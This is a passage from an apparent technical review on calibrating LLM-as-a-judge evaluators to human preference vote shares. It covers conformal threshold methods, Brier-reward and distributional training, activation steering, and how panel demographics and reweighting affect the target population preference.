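The threshold procedure assumes that the labelled comparisons are a random sample of the kind the judge will face later. Jung and colleagues tested a moderate violation of this assumption by setting the thresholds on responses from one group of chat models and applying them to responses from another. The procedure still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but at a target of 90% it gave verdicts on only 32% of pairs, compared with 48% before.

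Kargi and Salinas found a clearer failure in a related method, conformal prediction, which they used to put an interval around each new chat model's rating. They took models with both human and judge-based ratings and divided each model's error by its estimated standard error. To set the width of a new model's interval, they multiplied its estimated standard error by a value large enough to cover about 90% of these ratios. On held-out models from the same data, the intervals contained the human rating 92 to 96% of the time, depending on the judge.

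With the same multiplier, the intervals contained the human rating only 71% of the time on the newer Chatbot Arena data and 82% on the French site. Recalculating the multiplier from human ratings in the new data raised these figures to 94% and 95%. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the new models must be like a random draw from the same population as the old ones. The fitted β transferred to both datasets with little loss, so a correction can remain useful after its guarantee has failed.

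SCOPE, a 2026 method by Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, applies conformal prediction to individual comparisons. Kargi and Salinas describe it as selective, meaning it withholds verdicts on unreliable pairs. Standard conformal guarantees hold on average over possible labelled samples, so a threshold set from one unlucky sample can miss the target. Jung and colleagues' procedure limits the probability of drawing such a sample.

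Their procedure also assumes that disagreement tends to rise as confidence falls. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that real confidence scores may violate this assumption. They train a separate estimator to score verdicts higher, by a clear margin, when people agree with them than when people reject them. They report that it meets agreement targets more often across several datasets and judges.

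If the evaluator fixes the list of thresholds in advance, a violation should reduce the number of accepted verdicts without invalidating the guarantee. The procedure can end up with too much disagreement only if it passes the first threshold on the list whose true disagreement rate is too high, and the upper bound limits the chance of that to 10%. But if the judge's most confident verdicts are unusually poor, the tests fail at the start and the evaluator can accept no verdicts.

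Each guarantee covers only agreement with people sampled the same way as the labelled panel. A threshold set with crowdworkers' votes may not achieve the guaranteed agreement with a product's users. The guarantee also applies to the average over accepted verdicts, so a judge can meet it with 98% agreement on coding requests and 75% on poems.

The meaning of a guarantee also depends on the type of human label. The Chatbot Arena data had one vote per pair, so a 90% target there means that 90% of single votes match the accepted verdicts. For the summaries, the label was the majority of several votes, which is easier to match. A 90% guarantee against the majority votes of eleven-person panels could hold even if 30% of people disagreed with every accepted verdict.

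### Which pairs should people judge?

Sending every low-confidence pair to people can waste votes when the goal is to estimate vote shares. If a judge gives B a probability of 0.5 and people are evenly divided, that probability is already correct. More votes help most where the judge's estimate of the vote share is uncertain.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates these cases by treating the judge's forecast as worth a certain number of human votes. On ChaosNLI, the inference dataset with 100 votes per item, the fitted number for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was about five. If the same number applied to the kettle example, the judge's 0.7 would count as 3.5 votes out of five for B. Adding the panel's six votes out of ten gives 9.5 out of 15, or 0.63. Each further vote makes this estimate more certain, even if people remain divided.

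Lail then selected a tenth of the items for further labels. Choosing the items with the most uncertain vote shares removed 83% more error than choosing those whose next vote was hardest to predict. A vote is also harder to predict when people disagree. Choosing the items with the fewest existing labels did almost as well as choosing those with the most uncertain vote shares, because the judge's forecasts were about equally reliable on all items.

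The judge's stated confidence did not help identify its errors. On ChaosNLI, that confidence averaged above 90 out of 100, even though the judge's forecasts were about three times as far from the human vote shares as the two halves of the human panel were from each other.

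## Can a judge be trained to predict the vote share?

Training can bring a judge's probabilities closer to vote shares than rescaling can, because it can change which response the judge favours as well as its confidence. In the most direct study of preference judgements, however, temperature scaling alone achieved most of the improvement, and the votes came from a language model rather than people. Training on human votes has also produced gains, but mostly on single texts rather than response pairs.

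The training method depends on how many votes each pair has. With many votes, a judge can learn to imitate the vote share. With only one, it can learn by reinforcement. The judge states a probability, receives a reward that depends on the vote, and gradually shifts towards answers that receive higher rewards.

### Imitating the vote share

Li and colleagues tested both methods. For imitation, they wrote target answers and trained the judge to produce them. If six of ten votes were for B, the target contained the number 0.6, in some versions after a written explanation.

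The vote share of ten people is a noisy estimate of the population preference, but its errors average out over many similar pairs. A weakness of training the judge to write the vote share as text is that the loss ignores how far a wrong answer is from the target. If the target is 0.6, the loss depends only on the probability the judge gave to "0.6", so putting the remaining probability on "0.7" is penalised as much as putting it on "0.1".

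### Why one vote per pair can be enough

For pairs with one vote, Li and colleagues used a reward based on the Brier score, 1 − (p − Y)². Here p is the judge's stated probability for B, and the vote Y is 1 for B and 0 for A. With p* as the population preference, the expected reward is:

E[1 − (p − Y)²] = 1 − E[((p − p*) − (Y − p*))²]

= 1 − (p − p*)² − E[(Y − p*)²]

= 1 − p*(1 − p*) − (p − p*)²

The cross term disappears in the second line because Y has mean p*. Only the last term depends on the judge, and it is zero when p = p*. The judge therefore gets the highest expected reward by stating the population preference, even though it is never given a vote share.

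If the population preference in the kettle example is 0.6, a judge that outputs 0.6 scores 0.76 on average. An output of 0.7 scores 0.75, and an output of 1 scores 0.60. Squaring the distance is essential because, as shown earlier, a judge scored on the plain distance from single votes does best by backing the majority with full confidence.

An answer without a readable probability earns zero. Since a truthful answer earns at least 0.75 on average, the judge also learns to format its answer correctly. Li and colleagues prove the same result for a logarithmic reward, except where that reward limits extreme probabilities.

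The proof covers one pair at a time, but a judge trained on one vote per pair has to learn the vote share from similar pairs. Each vote pushes p, the judge's probability that B is preferred, towards 1 if the vote is for B and towards 0 if it is for A. The push is proportional to the distance between p and that endpoint. At p = 0.6, a vote for B pushes p up by 0.4 and a vote for A pushes it down by 0.6, so the pushes balance if 60% of votes on similar pairs are for B. A judge that can't distinguish clear pairs from contested ones will settle on their average vote share, as Coarse does.

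The training algorithm can upset this balance. Li and colleagues used GRPO, which generates a group of answers to the same prompt (32 in this study) and reinforces those with above-average rewards. GRPO normally also divides the reward differences by their spread within the group. When the 32 probabilities are close together, this division makes the upward and downward pushes about equally strong. The more frequent pushes then outweigh the rarer ones, and the judge can drift towards the majority's choice even though the reward is proper.

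### Ten votes on 5,000 pairs or one on 50,000

Li and colleagues gave each method 50,000 votes. The imitation method used 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and reinforcement learning used 50,000 pairs with one vote each. The pairs came from JudgeLM, a collection of requests with responses from 11 open models. Each pair also appeared in the training data with its responses swapped and its label reversed.

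The table shows results for 1,000 other pairs with ten votes each. "Squared error" is the mean squared difference between the judge's probability and the vote share.

| Method | Squared error, Gemma-2-9B | ECE, Gemma-2-9B | Agreement, Gemma-2-9B | Squared error, Qwen-2.5-7B | ECE, Qwen-2.5-7B | Agreement, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, untrained | 0.1255 | 0.1183 | 78% | 0.1823 | 0.1846 | 67% |
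| Token softmax after temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.0827 | 81% | 0.1173 | 0.1529 | 74% |
| Imitation | 0.0972 | 0.0972 | 83% | 0.1143 | 0.1341 | 83% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 0.1033 | 0.1111 | 82% | 0.1033 | 0.1095 | 81% |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.0934 | 0.1141 | 85% | 0.1192 | 0.1472 | 82% |
| Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0879 | 87% | 0.0893 | 0.1015 | 86% |

The Brier reward reduced squared error the most for both models. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, achieved about 85% of that reduction for Gemma and about 70% for Qwen. For Gemma, it also beat the other three training methods. Training had a clearer advantage in agreement, which temperature scaling can't improve.

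Even the best judge's predictions were far from most vote shares. Its squared error of 0.0764 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.28 per pair, or at least 0.23 after allowing for the noise in shares based on ten votes.

Temperature scaling also had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the Brier reward for Gemma, 0.0827 against 0.0879. This is weak evidence that it calibrates better, because the difference is small for a test with at most 1,000 pairs and because Li and colleagues measured ECE against majority verdicts, excluding ties. Against those verdicts, even a perfect forecaster of vote shares would look underconfident. For Qwen, the Brier reward had a much lower ECE than temperature scaling.

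Training also reduced position bias. With the Brier reward, Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders on 89% of pairs, up from 73% for its untrained stated probabilities. Qwen improved from 50% to 90%. The mean symmetry deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.10 for Gemma and from 0.35 to 0.10 for Qwen. The swapped copies in the training data probably helped, since they taught the judge that swapping the responses should swap their probabilities. Imitation used swapped copies too, and without reasoning it reached the same verdict in both orders on 84% of pairs for Gemma and 83% for Qwen.

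Li and colleagues conclude that single votes on many pairs are more useful than vote shares on fewer pairs, because the judge is trained on a greater variety. Their main comparison changes both the data and the training method, so they also trained Qwen with the Brier reward on the 5,000 ten-vote pairs. This version did better than the untrained model but worse than the one trained on 50,000 single votes, which supports their explanation.

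The two methods had equal budgets only for votes. Reinforcement learning had to generate and score at least 1.6 million answers, 32 for each of 50,000 pairs, whereas imitation made three passes over its much smaller dataset. A developer who has to collect new requests and responses would also pay for ten times as many pairs with reinforcement learning.

### Votes from a language model

Gemini-2.5-Flash cast every vote in these experiments, each under a randomly chosen persona. Six of the seven personas each had a special concern: factual accuracy, safety, tone, brevity, depth or creativity. The seventh, an everyday user, was four times as likely to be chosen as any of the others, so it cast about 40% of the votes.

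The researchers' choice of weights therefore partly determines the "population preference". If only the persona that values brevity prefers the shorter kettle answer, that answer gets about 10% of the votes. The answer would get 31% if the researchers had given this persona the same weight as the everyday user. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in real panels, so the choice of weights could affect many pairs.

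Ten votes from one model also share that model's mistakes. If Gemini misses a factual error under every persona, the vote is unanimous, and the trained judge learns to be confident. Simulated votes are still useful for testing a training method, because they are cheap and researchers can draw as many as they need from the same source. The experiments show that a judge can learn to predict the votes of a persona-prompted model, but they do not show whether it can then predict human votes.

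Li and colleagues used human votes in two tests, neither of which measured calibration to vote shares on single pairs. One test used PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs, each judged by three experts. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority on 73.2% of these pairs, compared with a published 66.5% for GPT-4. The comparison doesn't include untrained Gemma, so it can't show how much of the agreement came from the training. PandaLM's three votes per pair would have been enough to estimate the model's squared error from the human population preference, using the correction for small panels described earlier.

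The other test used 900 Chatbot Arena prompts to compare two Google models, Gemma 1.0 and Gemma 1.1. Gemma 1.0 won 43% of the human comparisons. Six judging methods based on Qwen-2.5-7B predicted between 31% and 74%, and the trained judges came closer than the untrained ones. The closest prediction was 37%. If each probability is the chance that people prefer Gemma 1.0's response, even the closest method has a calibration error of at least 0.07 on these pairs, the gap between its average prediction and the human win rate.

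Both judges date from 2024, so the gains may not carry over to newer models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested stated confidence as a replacement for token probabilities on three benchmarks. Stated confidence improved calibration, and newer flagship models kept their accuracy, while older models lost some. An untrained judge from 2026 may be a stronger baseline than the ones in Li and colleagues' study.

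### Training on human votes

In *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), later published at NeurIPS as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained judges to match the distribution of human labels. The method reads the judge's prediction from the token probabilities of the possible labels, not from a probability the judge writes. It measures the mismatch with KL divergence, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all labels, where p is the human share and q is the judge's probability. KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal.

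The table gives the KL divergence for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Data | Type of item | Human ratings per item | Untrained | Trained on majority labels | Trained on human distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | single inference item | 5 | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| MNLI | single inference item | 5 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| SummEval | single summary, rated 1 to 5 | 3 experts and 5 crowdworkers | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
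| MT-Bench | response pair | at least 1 | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Much of the improvement on response pairs came from removing extreme overconfidence. A judge that gave each verdict (A, B or tie) a probability of one third would have a divergence of at most 1.10, far below the untrained model's 3.36. Training on human distributions raised agreement with the most common human verdict only from 62.0% to 63.6%. GPT-4o reached 68.5% without this training, though its divergence was 2.48.

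The training loss combines the KL divergence with a penalty for giving the majority label a low probability. Chen and colleagues found that weights of 0.8 and 0.2 worked well. The second term stabilises training, but it also pushes the judge's prediction above the majority's actual vote share. If people split 60 to 40, the combined loss is lowest when the judge gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68 instead of 0.6.

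Another part of the method makes the judge less certain. Before each update, the algorithm changes the human distribution, within a fixed distance, to the version that fits the judge's output worst. With two options and the distance Chen and colleagues used, each share can change by up to 0.18, so a unanimous vote may become an 82 to 18 split. The adjustment accounts for the error in estimating the population preference from a few votes.

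On MT-Bench, this step produced almost all of the gain over training on majority labels. Without it, the KL divergence was 0.831, compared with 0.833 for majority labels and 0.675 for the full method. When a pair has only one vote, its vote share and its majority label are identical, so matching the distribution adds no information. The KL divergence on such pairs is the log loss on single votes. A lower value shows that the judge forecasts those votes better, but not that it matches the vote share on each pair.

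*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) found that the five crowd ratings in SummEval were identical copies in 807 of the 1,600 records, and that the crowd averages had almost no correlation with the experts' ratings. The study used only the three expert ratings. A judge trained to match the distribution of all eight ratings may partly be learning an error in the data.

### Steering a judge without retraining it

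Lyu and colleagues left the judge's parameters unchanged. A language model processes text in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Their method, Human-Residual Steering, adds a correction to this list at one layer, and the remaining layers run as usual. A small linear model calculates the correction for each item from the list itself and the judge's original scores for the possible ratings. They trained this linear model on individual human ratings with proper scoring rules.

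Only one of the 14 benchmarks used to test the method consists of response pairs. It has 8,827 pairs of coding responses from HelpSteer3, and three people rated each pair on a six-level preference scale. The other 13 benchmarks contain single items, such as summaries, chat responses and descriptions of moral conflicts. Most have three to five human ratings per item, though one has a median of eight and another uses ChaosNLI's 100 votes for testing.

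The table compares methods by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap. All results are for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | HelpSteer3 response pairs | Average of all 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0.641 | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.608 | 0.476 |
| NAPHA | 0.600 | 0.449 |
| NAPHA with log-probabilities | 0.582 | 0.396 |
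| Dirichlet calibration | 0.576 | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.546 | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning by Chen and colleagues' method | 0.519 | 0.338 |

Dirichlet calibration corrects the judge's output and can adjust each rating separately, whereas temperature scaling adjusts them all with a single number. It achieved about 83% of the best average improvement, but only about 53% of the best improvement on response pairs. Fine-tuning gave the best results on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. It trained about 10 million parameters, compared with at most 115,000 for steering.

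On the response pairs, training also improved the judge's predictions of which response people preferred, and by how much. The rank correlation between the judge's expected rating and the average human rating was 0.17 without training, 0.51 with steering and 0.63 with fine-tuning. Temperature scaling can do little to improve this correlation. The gains are direct evidence that training on human votes can improve more than a judge's confidence, although the untrained judge was unusually weak on these pairs.

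The remaining distances are partly due to the small panels. If people were evenly split between two of the six levels, a judge that predicted this split exactly would still average a distance of 0.21 from the ratings of a three-person panel. The results therefore rank the methods but don't show how close any judge came to the population preference.

ChaosNLI gives a cleaner test because it has 100 votes per item. Lyu and colleagues trained a judge on other inference items with five votes each, then tested it on ChaosNLI. The distance from the human vote shares was 0.371 for the untrained judge, 0.220 with temperature scaling, 0.198 with steering and 0.184 with fine-tuning. A judge can therefore learn from small panels to predict a large panel's vote shares more closely, at least when it labels single items.

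"Post-hoc alignment of LLM-judges to human judgment distribution" (Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues, 2026) presents NAPHA, a method that corrects the judge's output without changing the model. It sorts items into three groups by how evenly the judge spreads its probability over the labels, then fits a separate small neural network to the human vote shares in each group. This could help if a judge's confident forecasts need a different correction from its uncertain ones.

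In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the grouping didn't help. A single network of the same kind had an average distance of 0.416, lower than NAPHA's 0.449, and on the response pairs the two were almost equal (0.601 and 0.600). Splitting the data gives each network only a third of the examples, which is a disadvantage on small benchmarks. But these scores come from a re-implementation that used token probabilities, and Steindl and colleagues designed the method for probabilities that the judge states in words, so the original version could perform differently.

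Training also worked better than correcting the output in a study of emotion labels. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) applied temperature scaling, a bias correction and isotonic regression to four untrained judges, using 2,000 single texts with human label distributions. Isotonic regression helped the most, but even the best corrected judge was substantially further from the human distributions than a fine-tuned model.

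### How training transfers to new tasks

A judge trained on one kind of item may predict votes poorly on another. Lyu and colleagues trained each method on one of seven rating benchmarks and tested it on the other six. They scored individual ratings with a version of the Brier score for ordered categories, where lower is better.

| Method | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on another benchmark |
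|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 1.096 | 1.096 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.489 | 0.732 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.473 | 0.850 |
| Fine-tuning by Chen and colleagues' method | 0.450 | 0.786 |

On unfamiliar data, all three methods still improved on the untrained judge on average, but Dirichlet calibration went from the least accurate of the three to the most accurate. Fine-tuning and steering can capture more of what people value in a particular task, and some of that doesn't apply to other tasks. A developer who trains a judge on coding comparisons would therefore need to test it on creative writing before using its probabilities there.

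The amount of training data matters too. With 100 training items, Dirichlet calibration beat fine-tuning and steering on two of three benchmarks, and steering was best on the third. With 1,000 items from DynaSent, a set of sentences that people label by sentiment, fine-tuning scored 0.451, compared with 0.482 for steering and 0.491 for Dirichlet calibration. These item counts don't include the additional labelled items that the researchers used to choose settings.

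The gains on HelpSteer3's response pairs required 5,336 training pairs with three ratings each, or about 16,000 ratings. A developer with that many ratings can also use the trained judge to reduce the number of human ratings that later surveys need. Lyu and colleagues simulated an evaluator who has human ratings for 10% of the items and combines them with the judge's predictions to estimate the average rating. With the steered judge, the estimate was as precise as one from 38 to 39% more human ratings, while the untrained judge gave little benefit or made the estimate less precise.

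## Does the panel's vote share represent the people it stands for?

A panel's vote share differs from the population's preference if the panel over-represents a group that prefers different responses from everyone else. Paid survey participants and visitors to comparison sites differ from the general public, and preferences between chat models vary with age, country and language. It is harder to establish how large the resulting error is on a single response pair, because the largest studies compare rankings of models, not vote shares.

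### Two groups and one panel

The population preference depends on who belongs to the population. If group g makes up a share w_g of it and prefers B with probability p_g, then

population preference = Σ w_g × p_g

A panel averages the same group preferences, but uses each group's share of the panel, s_g, in place of w_g. Its expected error is therefore

Σ (s_g − w_g) × p_g

Suppose 90% of younger people and 30% of older people prefer B. On a panel that is 80% younger people, B's vote share will be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 on average. If the population is evenly split between the two groups, 60% of it prefers B, so a judge calibrated to the panel will overestimate the population's preference for B by 18 percentage points. With two groups, the error is how much one group is overrepresented on the panel (0.30) multiplied by the difference between the groups' preferences (0.60), so it is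 zero if either is zero.

More votes from the same pool would narrow the 95% interval but wouldn't correct the estimate. With 10,000 votes, the interval would run from about 0.77 to 0.79, which excludes the right answer.

This kind of error can look like ordinary overconfidence. Suppose that on another pair, 30% of younger people and 90% of older people prefer B. The panel then gives A 58% of the votes, while the population gives it 40%. On both pairs, the panel's favourite has 18 points less support in the population than on the panel. Temperature scaling could reduce the judge's confidence, but it couldn't correct the wrong winner on the second pair.

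### Differences by country, language and age

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. Each person wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversial subjects, and rated up to four responses from 1 to 100. The researchers converted the ratings into comparisons to rank 21 chat models. Relative to the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa.

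Some of these shifts may be noise, since rankings from random samples of 100 participants also varied considerably. People from different places may also ask about different things, so a model can rank lower in one region because of the prompts there. However, Kirk and colleagues found that differences between individuals persisted within clusters of near-identical prompts. In one such cluster, which asked whether God exists, seven religious and seven non-religious people gave the ratings.

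Model rankings varied more by age than by ethnicity or politics in a larger study from the UK and US. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 Prolific participants talked to two anonymous models side by side and chose the better one. Among the 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

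These ranks are a poor measure of how much the votes differed, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a tiny change in win rate could move them several places. Participants also chose their own topics. The researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of panel matters.

Which of two models wins can even depend on the language of the prompt. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) grouped votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) by prompt language. They drew two different language groups at random, with larger groups more likely to be chosen, and checked whether both preferred the same model. For the five most divided pairs of models, the two groups disagreed 42 to 47% of the time. These pairs are extreme cases, and the language groups differ in their prompts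 and responses as well as their voters.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest comparison between countries because it used the same responses in each one. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four translated responses to each, which gives about 5,000 votes per prompt. Three of the four responses expressed different values, such as a religious, a secular and a balanced reply to someone who has suffered a loss. People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, so knowing someone's country isn't enough to predict their choice.

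Ordinary response pairs can hide such differences. Zhang and colleagues also sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 models. In 60 to 80% of cases, the set contained no response expressing traditional values, or none emphasising economic and physical security. Religious and secular people may vote alike when both responses in a pair are secular, and in that case an unrepresentative panel does no harm. But a judge calibrated on such pairs could still fail when a new model gives a religious response.

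The same team then built the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement over the same four responses, whereas PRISM has only one person per prompt. DICES, a 2023 dataset, has several raters per conversation and records their demographics. Its raters assessed safety, so it is better suited to studying who considers a conversation unsafe than which of two responses people prefer.

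### Crowdworkers and experts

Experts and crowdworkers differ most clearly on factual errors. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), short answers with several major factual errors received an Elo rating of 955 from crowdworkers judging accuracy, while short correct answers received 963. With that gap, the correct answers would be expected to win about 51% of votes. Experts found factual errors much more reliably, though not perfectly. When judging helpfulness, experts also preferred longer answers more strongly than crowdworkers did, so replacing crowdworkers with experts would change the panel's preference for length as well as the number of errors it misses.

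Experts and crowdworkers may also use ties differently. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025) collected comparisons of responses that people and language models wrote from retrieved documents. In a check on 30 items, experts chose "neutral" more often than crowdworkers, who tended to avoid it. A pair that experts consider equal could therefore split the crowd vote, or produce a narrow win if the crowd leans slightly one way.

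A model judge can agree with one group of people more than another. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), a model judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time on both dietetics and mental health, significantly more often than it agreed with specialists. Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with specialists but lowered it with lay users to 76%. The experiment measured verdicts rather than probabilities, but a judge that makes different errors for each group can't be equally well calibrated to both.

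Crowdworkers can also be a poor substitute for trained people when labelling single texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 papers. Language models agreed with the human coders more than crowdworkers did in 11 of them, with an average alpha of 0.329 for the models and 0.199 for the crowdworkers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

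Experts can agree closely on some qualities. Two experts who rated single emotional-support responses for *What Users Cannot See* (2026) had a kappa of 0.80 on a factor called Soothe and 0.69 on one called Reframe, although the 95% interval for Reframe ran from 0.39 to 0.85. On more subjective questions, *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as part of what researchers should measure. So an expert panel also has a vote share, and its majority isn't automatically correct.

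### Arena voters and paid panels

Visitors to public comparison sites, or arenas, choose to take part. By January 2024, *Chatbot Arena* had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The French government runs a similar French-language site, where Kargi and Salinas tested their correction. According to *compar:IA* (2026), that site's visitors tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools. They may also write short prompts to test the models, whereas ordinary users would have a real task.

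The voters can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the Chatbot Arena electorate as "a large and changing public". A judge calibrated to last year's votes could therefore become miscalibrated even if the judge and the responses stay the same.

Kirk and colleagues used the same method to rank models from the votes of PRISM's paid participants and Chatbot Arena's self-selected users. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better in Chatbot Arena, while open models such as Zephyr-7B did worse. But PRISM's prompts are often about values and Chatbot Arena's are often about coding, so the difference could come from the voters, the prompts or both. A fair test would show both groups the same response pairs.

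Kargi and Salinas's correction carried over from Chatbot Arena to the French site for most judges. But the voters on both sites are volunteers, so this doesn't show that the correction would work for the general public.

Paid participants are volunteers too. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) recruited a Prolific sample that matched US adults on gender and 2020 presidential vote but still had too many people aged 25 to 44. Even PRISM's census-matched samples for the UK and US had some remaining skew, which the researchers could only partly correct.

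### Reweighting the votes

If evaluators know which group each voter belongs to, they can estimate the population preference from an unbalanced panel:

reweighted vote share = Σ w_g × v_g

Here v_g is the vote share for B within group g of the panel. In the earlier example, if 72 of 80 younger people and 6 of 20 older people vote for B, the reweighted share is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60. This is the same as multiplying each vote by w_g / s_g, which is 0.625 for a younger person and 2.5 for an older person.

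The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now depends on 20 people. The estimate's standard error is 0.054, about the same as for a balanced panel of 52. In a panel of ten with two older people, each older person would determine a quarter of the result. If evaluators draw ten people at random from the same pool, 11% of panels will have no older people, so reweighting will be impossible.

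Evaluators can avoid this problem when they test calibration, because they don't need a vote share for each pair. They can pool single votes from many pairs and weight each vote by w_g / s_g when they compute the vote fraction in each bin. This works if they assign pairs to voters at random. On an arena, where visitors write their own prompts, giving older people's votes more weight also gives more weight to the subjects that older people ask about.

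Small cells become a bigger problem when several traits matter. Three age groups, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations, the categories that Petrova and colleagues used for the US, make 36 combinations. A panel of 100 would have fewer than three people in each on average. The researchers therefore estimated a separate adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and affiliation, and shrank uncertain adjustments towards zero. They then adjusted each chat model's score to match the population:

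population score = overall score + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average political adjustment)

Each average uses census shares as weights. The method needs far fewer votes than 36 separate estimates, but it assumes that the effects are additive. If older and younger Democrats differ in one way, and older and younger Republicans differ in the opposite way, the formula misses both differences.

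Evaluators who want a vote share on contested pairs should convert each group's score to a probability before averaging. The scores work like log-odds, and averaging log-odds gives a different result from averaging votes. If two equal-sized groups prefer B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the population preference is 0.60, but averaging the log-odds and then converting gives 0.66. The difference is negligible when the groups nearly agree.

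Weighting can't correct for a trait that the evaluator didn't record or include. Suppose AI enthusiasts prefer B at 0.9 and everyone else at 0.3, and that enthusiasts are 80% of the panel in every age group but half of the population. B's share is then 0.78 in every age group on the panel, so weighting by age leaves it at 0.78, while the population's share is 0.60. The wide differences within each country in the YouGov survey suggest that national labels leave much of the disagreement unexplained. Census figures also can't correct for the selection by interest in AI that compar:IA describes.

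When the group preferences are known but the population shares are not, Khalaf and colleagues consider every mix that moves up to a fraction ρ of the weight from some groups to others. On a single pair, this changes the population preference by at most ρ times the largest difference between groups. In the example, an even starting split and ρ = 0.1 give a range from 0.54 to 0.66. This range is more informative than a precise 0.60 that depends on a guess about who the users are.

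### When one probability describes no group

The 0.60 in the example is right for the population, but it is 30 points too low for younger people and 30 points too high for older people, most of whom prefer the other response. The pooled probability would also be 0.60 for a pair on which 60% of each group preferred B, but choosing either response in that pair would not satisfy one group at the other's expense.

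Pooled preferences can also violate the Bradley–Terry formula, even when each group follows it. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, show that training a reward model amounts to estimating the implicit preferences of an annotator who follows an assumed rule of choice, and warn that this may work badly for annotators with diverse viewpoints. Suppose 90% of younger people prefer B to A and 90% prefer C to B, while both figures are 30% for older people. If each group follows the formula exactly, 99% of younger people and 16% of older people prefer C to A, an average of 57%. A single reward model fitted to the pooled preferences, which are 60% for each of the first two comparisons, would predict 69%.

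The choice of panel can also affect whose preferences are met. Kirk and colleagues simulated small panels that each picked their favourite chat model for everyone, then measured how highly other participants rated it. In the US sample, panels of 100 men gave worse results for the whole sample than representative panels did. Panels of 100 white people did at least as well as representative panels for the whole sample, but their choices left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model was the first choice in only 45% of the conversations where it appeared alongside up to three others.

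Reporting results by group reveals such differences, but it needs many more votes. The study by Petrova and colleagues had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons in each of its 22 groups. Its 28 models form 378 pairings, so each group averaged only five to seven votes per pairing, far too few to estimate a vote share for any single pair of responses. Detecting a difference between groups that prefer B at 0.65 and 0.55 takes about 370 votes from each group.

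Checking a judge's calibration by group takes fewer votes, since the votes can come from different pairs. If 500 votes are enough for one calibration slope, 22 slopes need 11,000 votes, or fewer if the same person counts towards an age group, an ethnic group and a political affiliation. This would show, for example, whether the judge is overconfident in general when predicting older people's preferences, but not on which pairs.

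### Whose preferences should count?

The calibration condition, E[Y | p(x) = c] = c, does not specify whose vote Y is. The table shows what happens to a judge that outputs 0.78 on pairs like the first example. For the experts, the table assumes that B contains an error that nine in ten of them notice.

| Target population | Share of younger people | Preference for B | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
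| People like the panel | 80% | 0.78 | none |
| General public | 50% | 0.60 | 0.18 too high |
| Users of a service for older people | 20% | 0.42 | 0.36 too high |
| Subject experts | not relevant | 0.10 | 0.68 too high |

Chat models affect many people who would never visit an arena, which is the case for using a representative sample of the public. Petrova and colleagues argue that tuning models on feedback from a narrow, technically skilled group can exclude everyone else. Kirk and colleagues also consider it a matter of justice that people have a say in systems that affect them. But most people in a representative sample couldn't judge two solutions to a programming problem, so their votes would add noise or reward presentation.

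Those who favour sampling actual users can reply that a developer needs to know what its own customers will prefer, and a census sample doesn't measure that. But current users are a selected group as well. If a product serves older people badly, few of them will use it, and a judge calibrated to its users will give older people's preferences little weight. Arena visitors are also an uncertain stand-in for a product's users, as the differences in prompts on compar:IA show.

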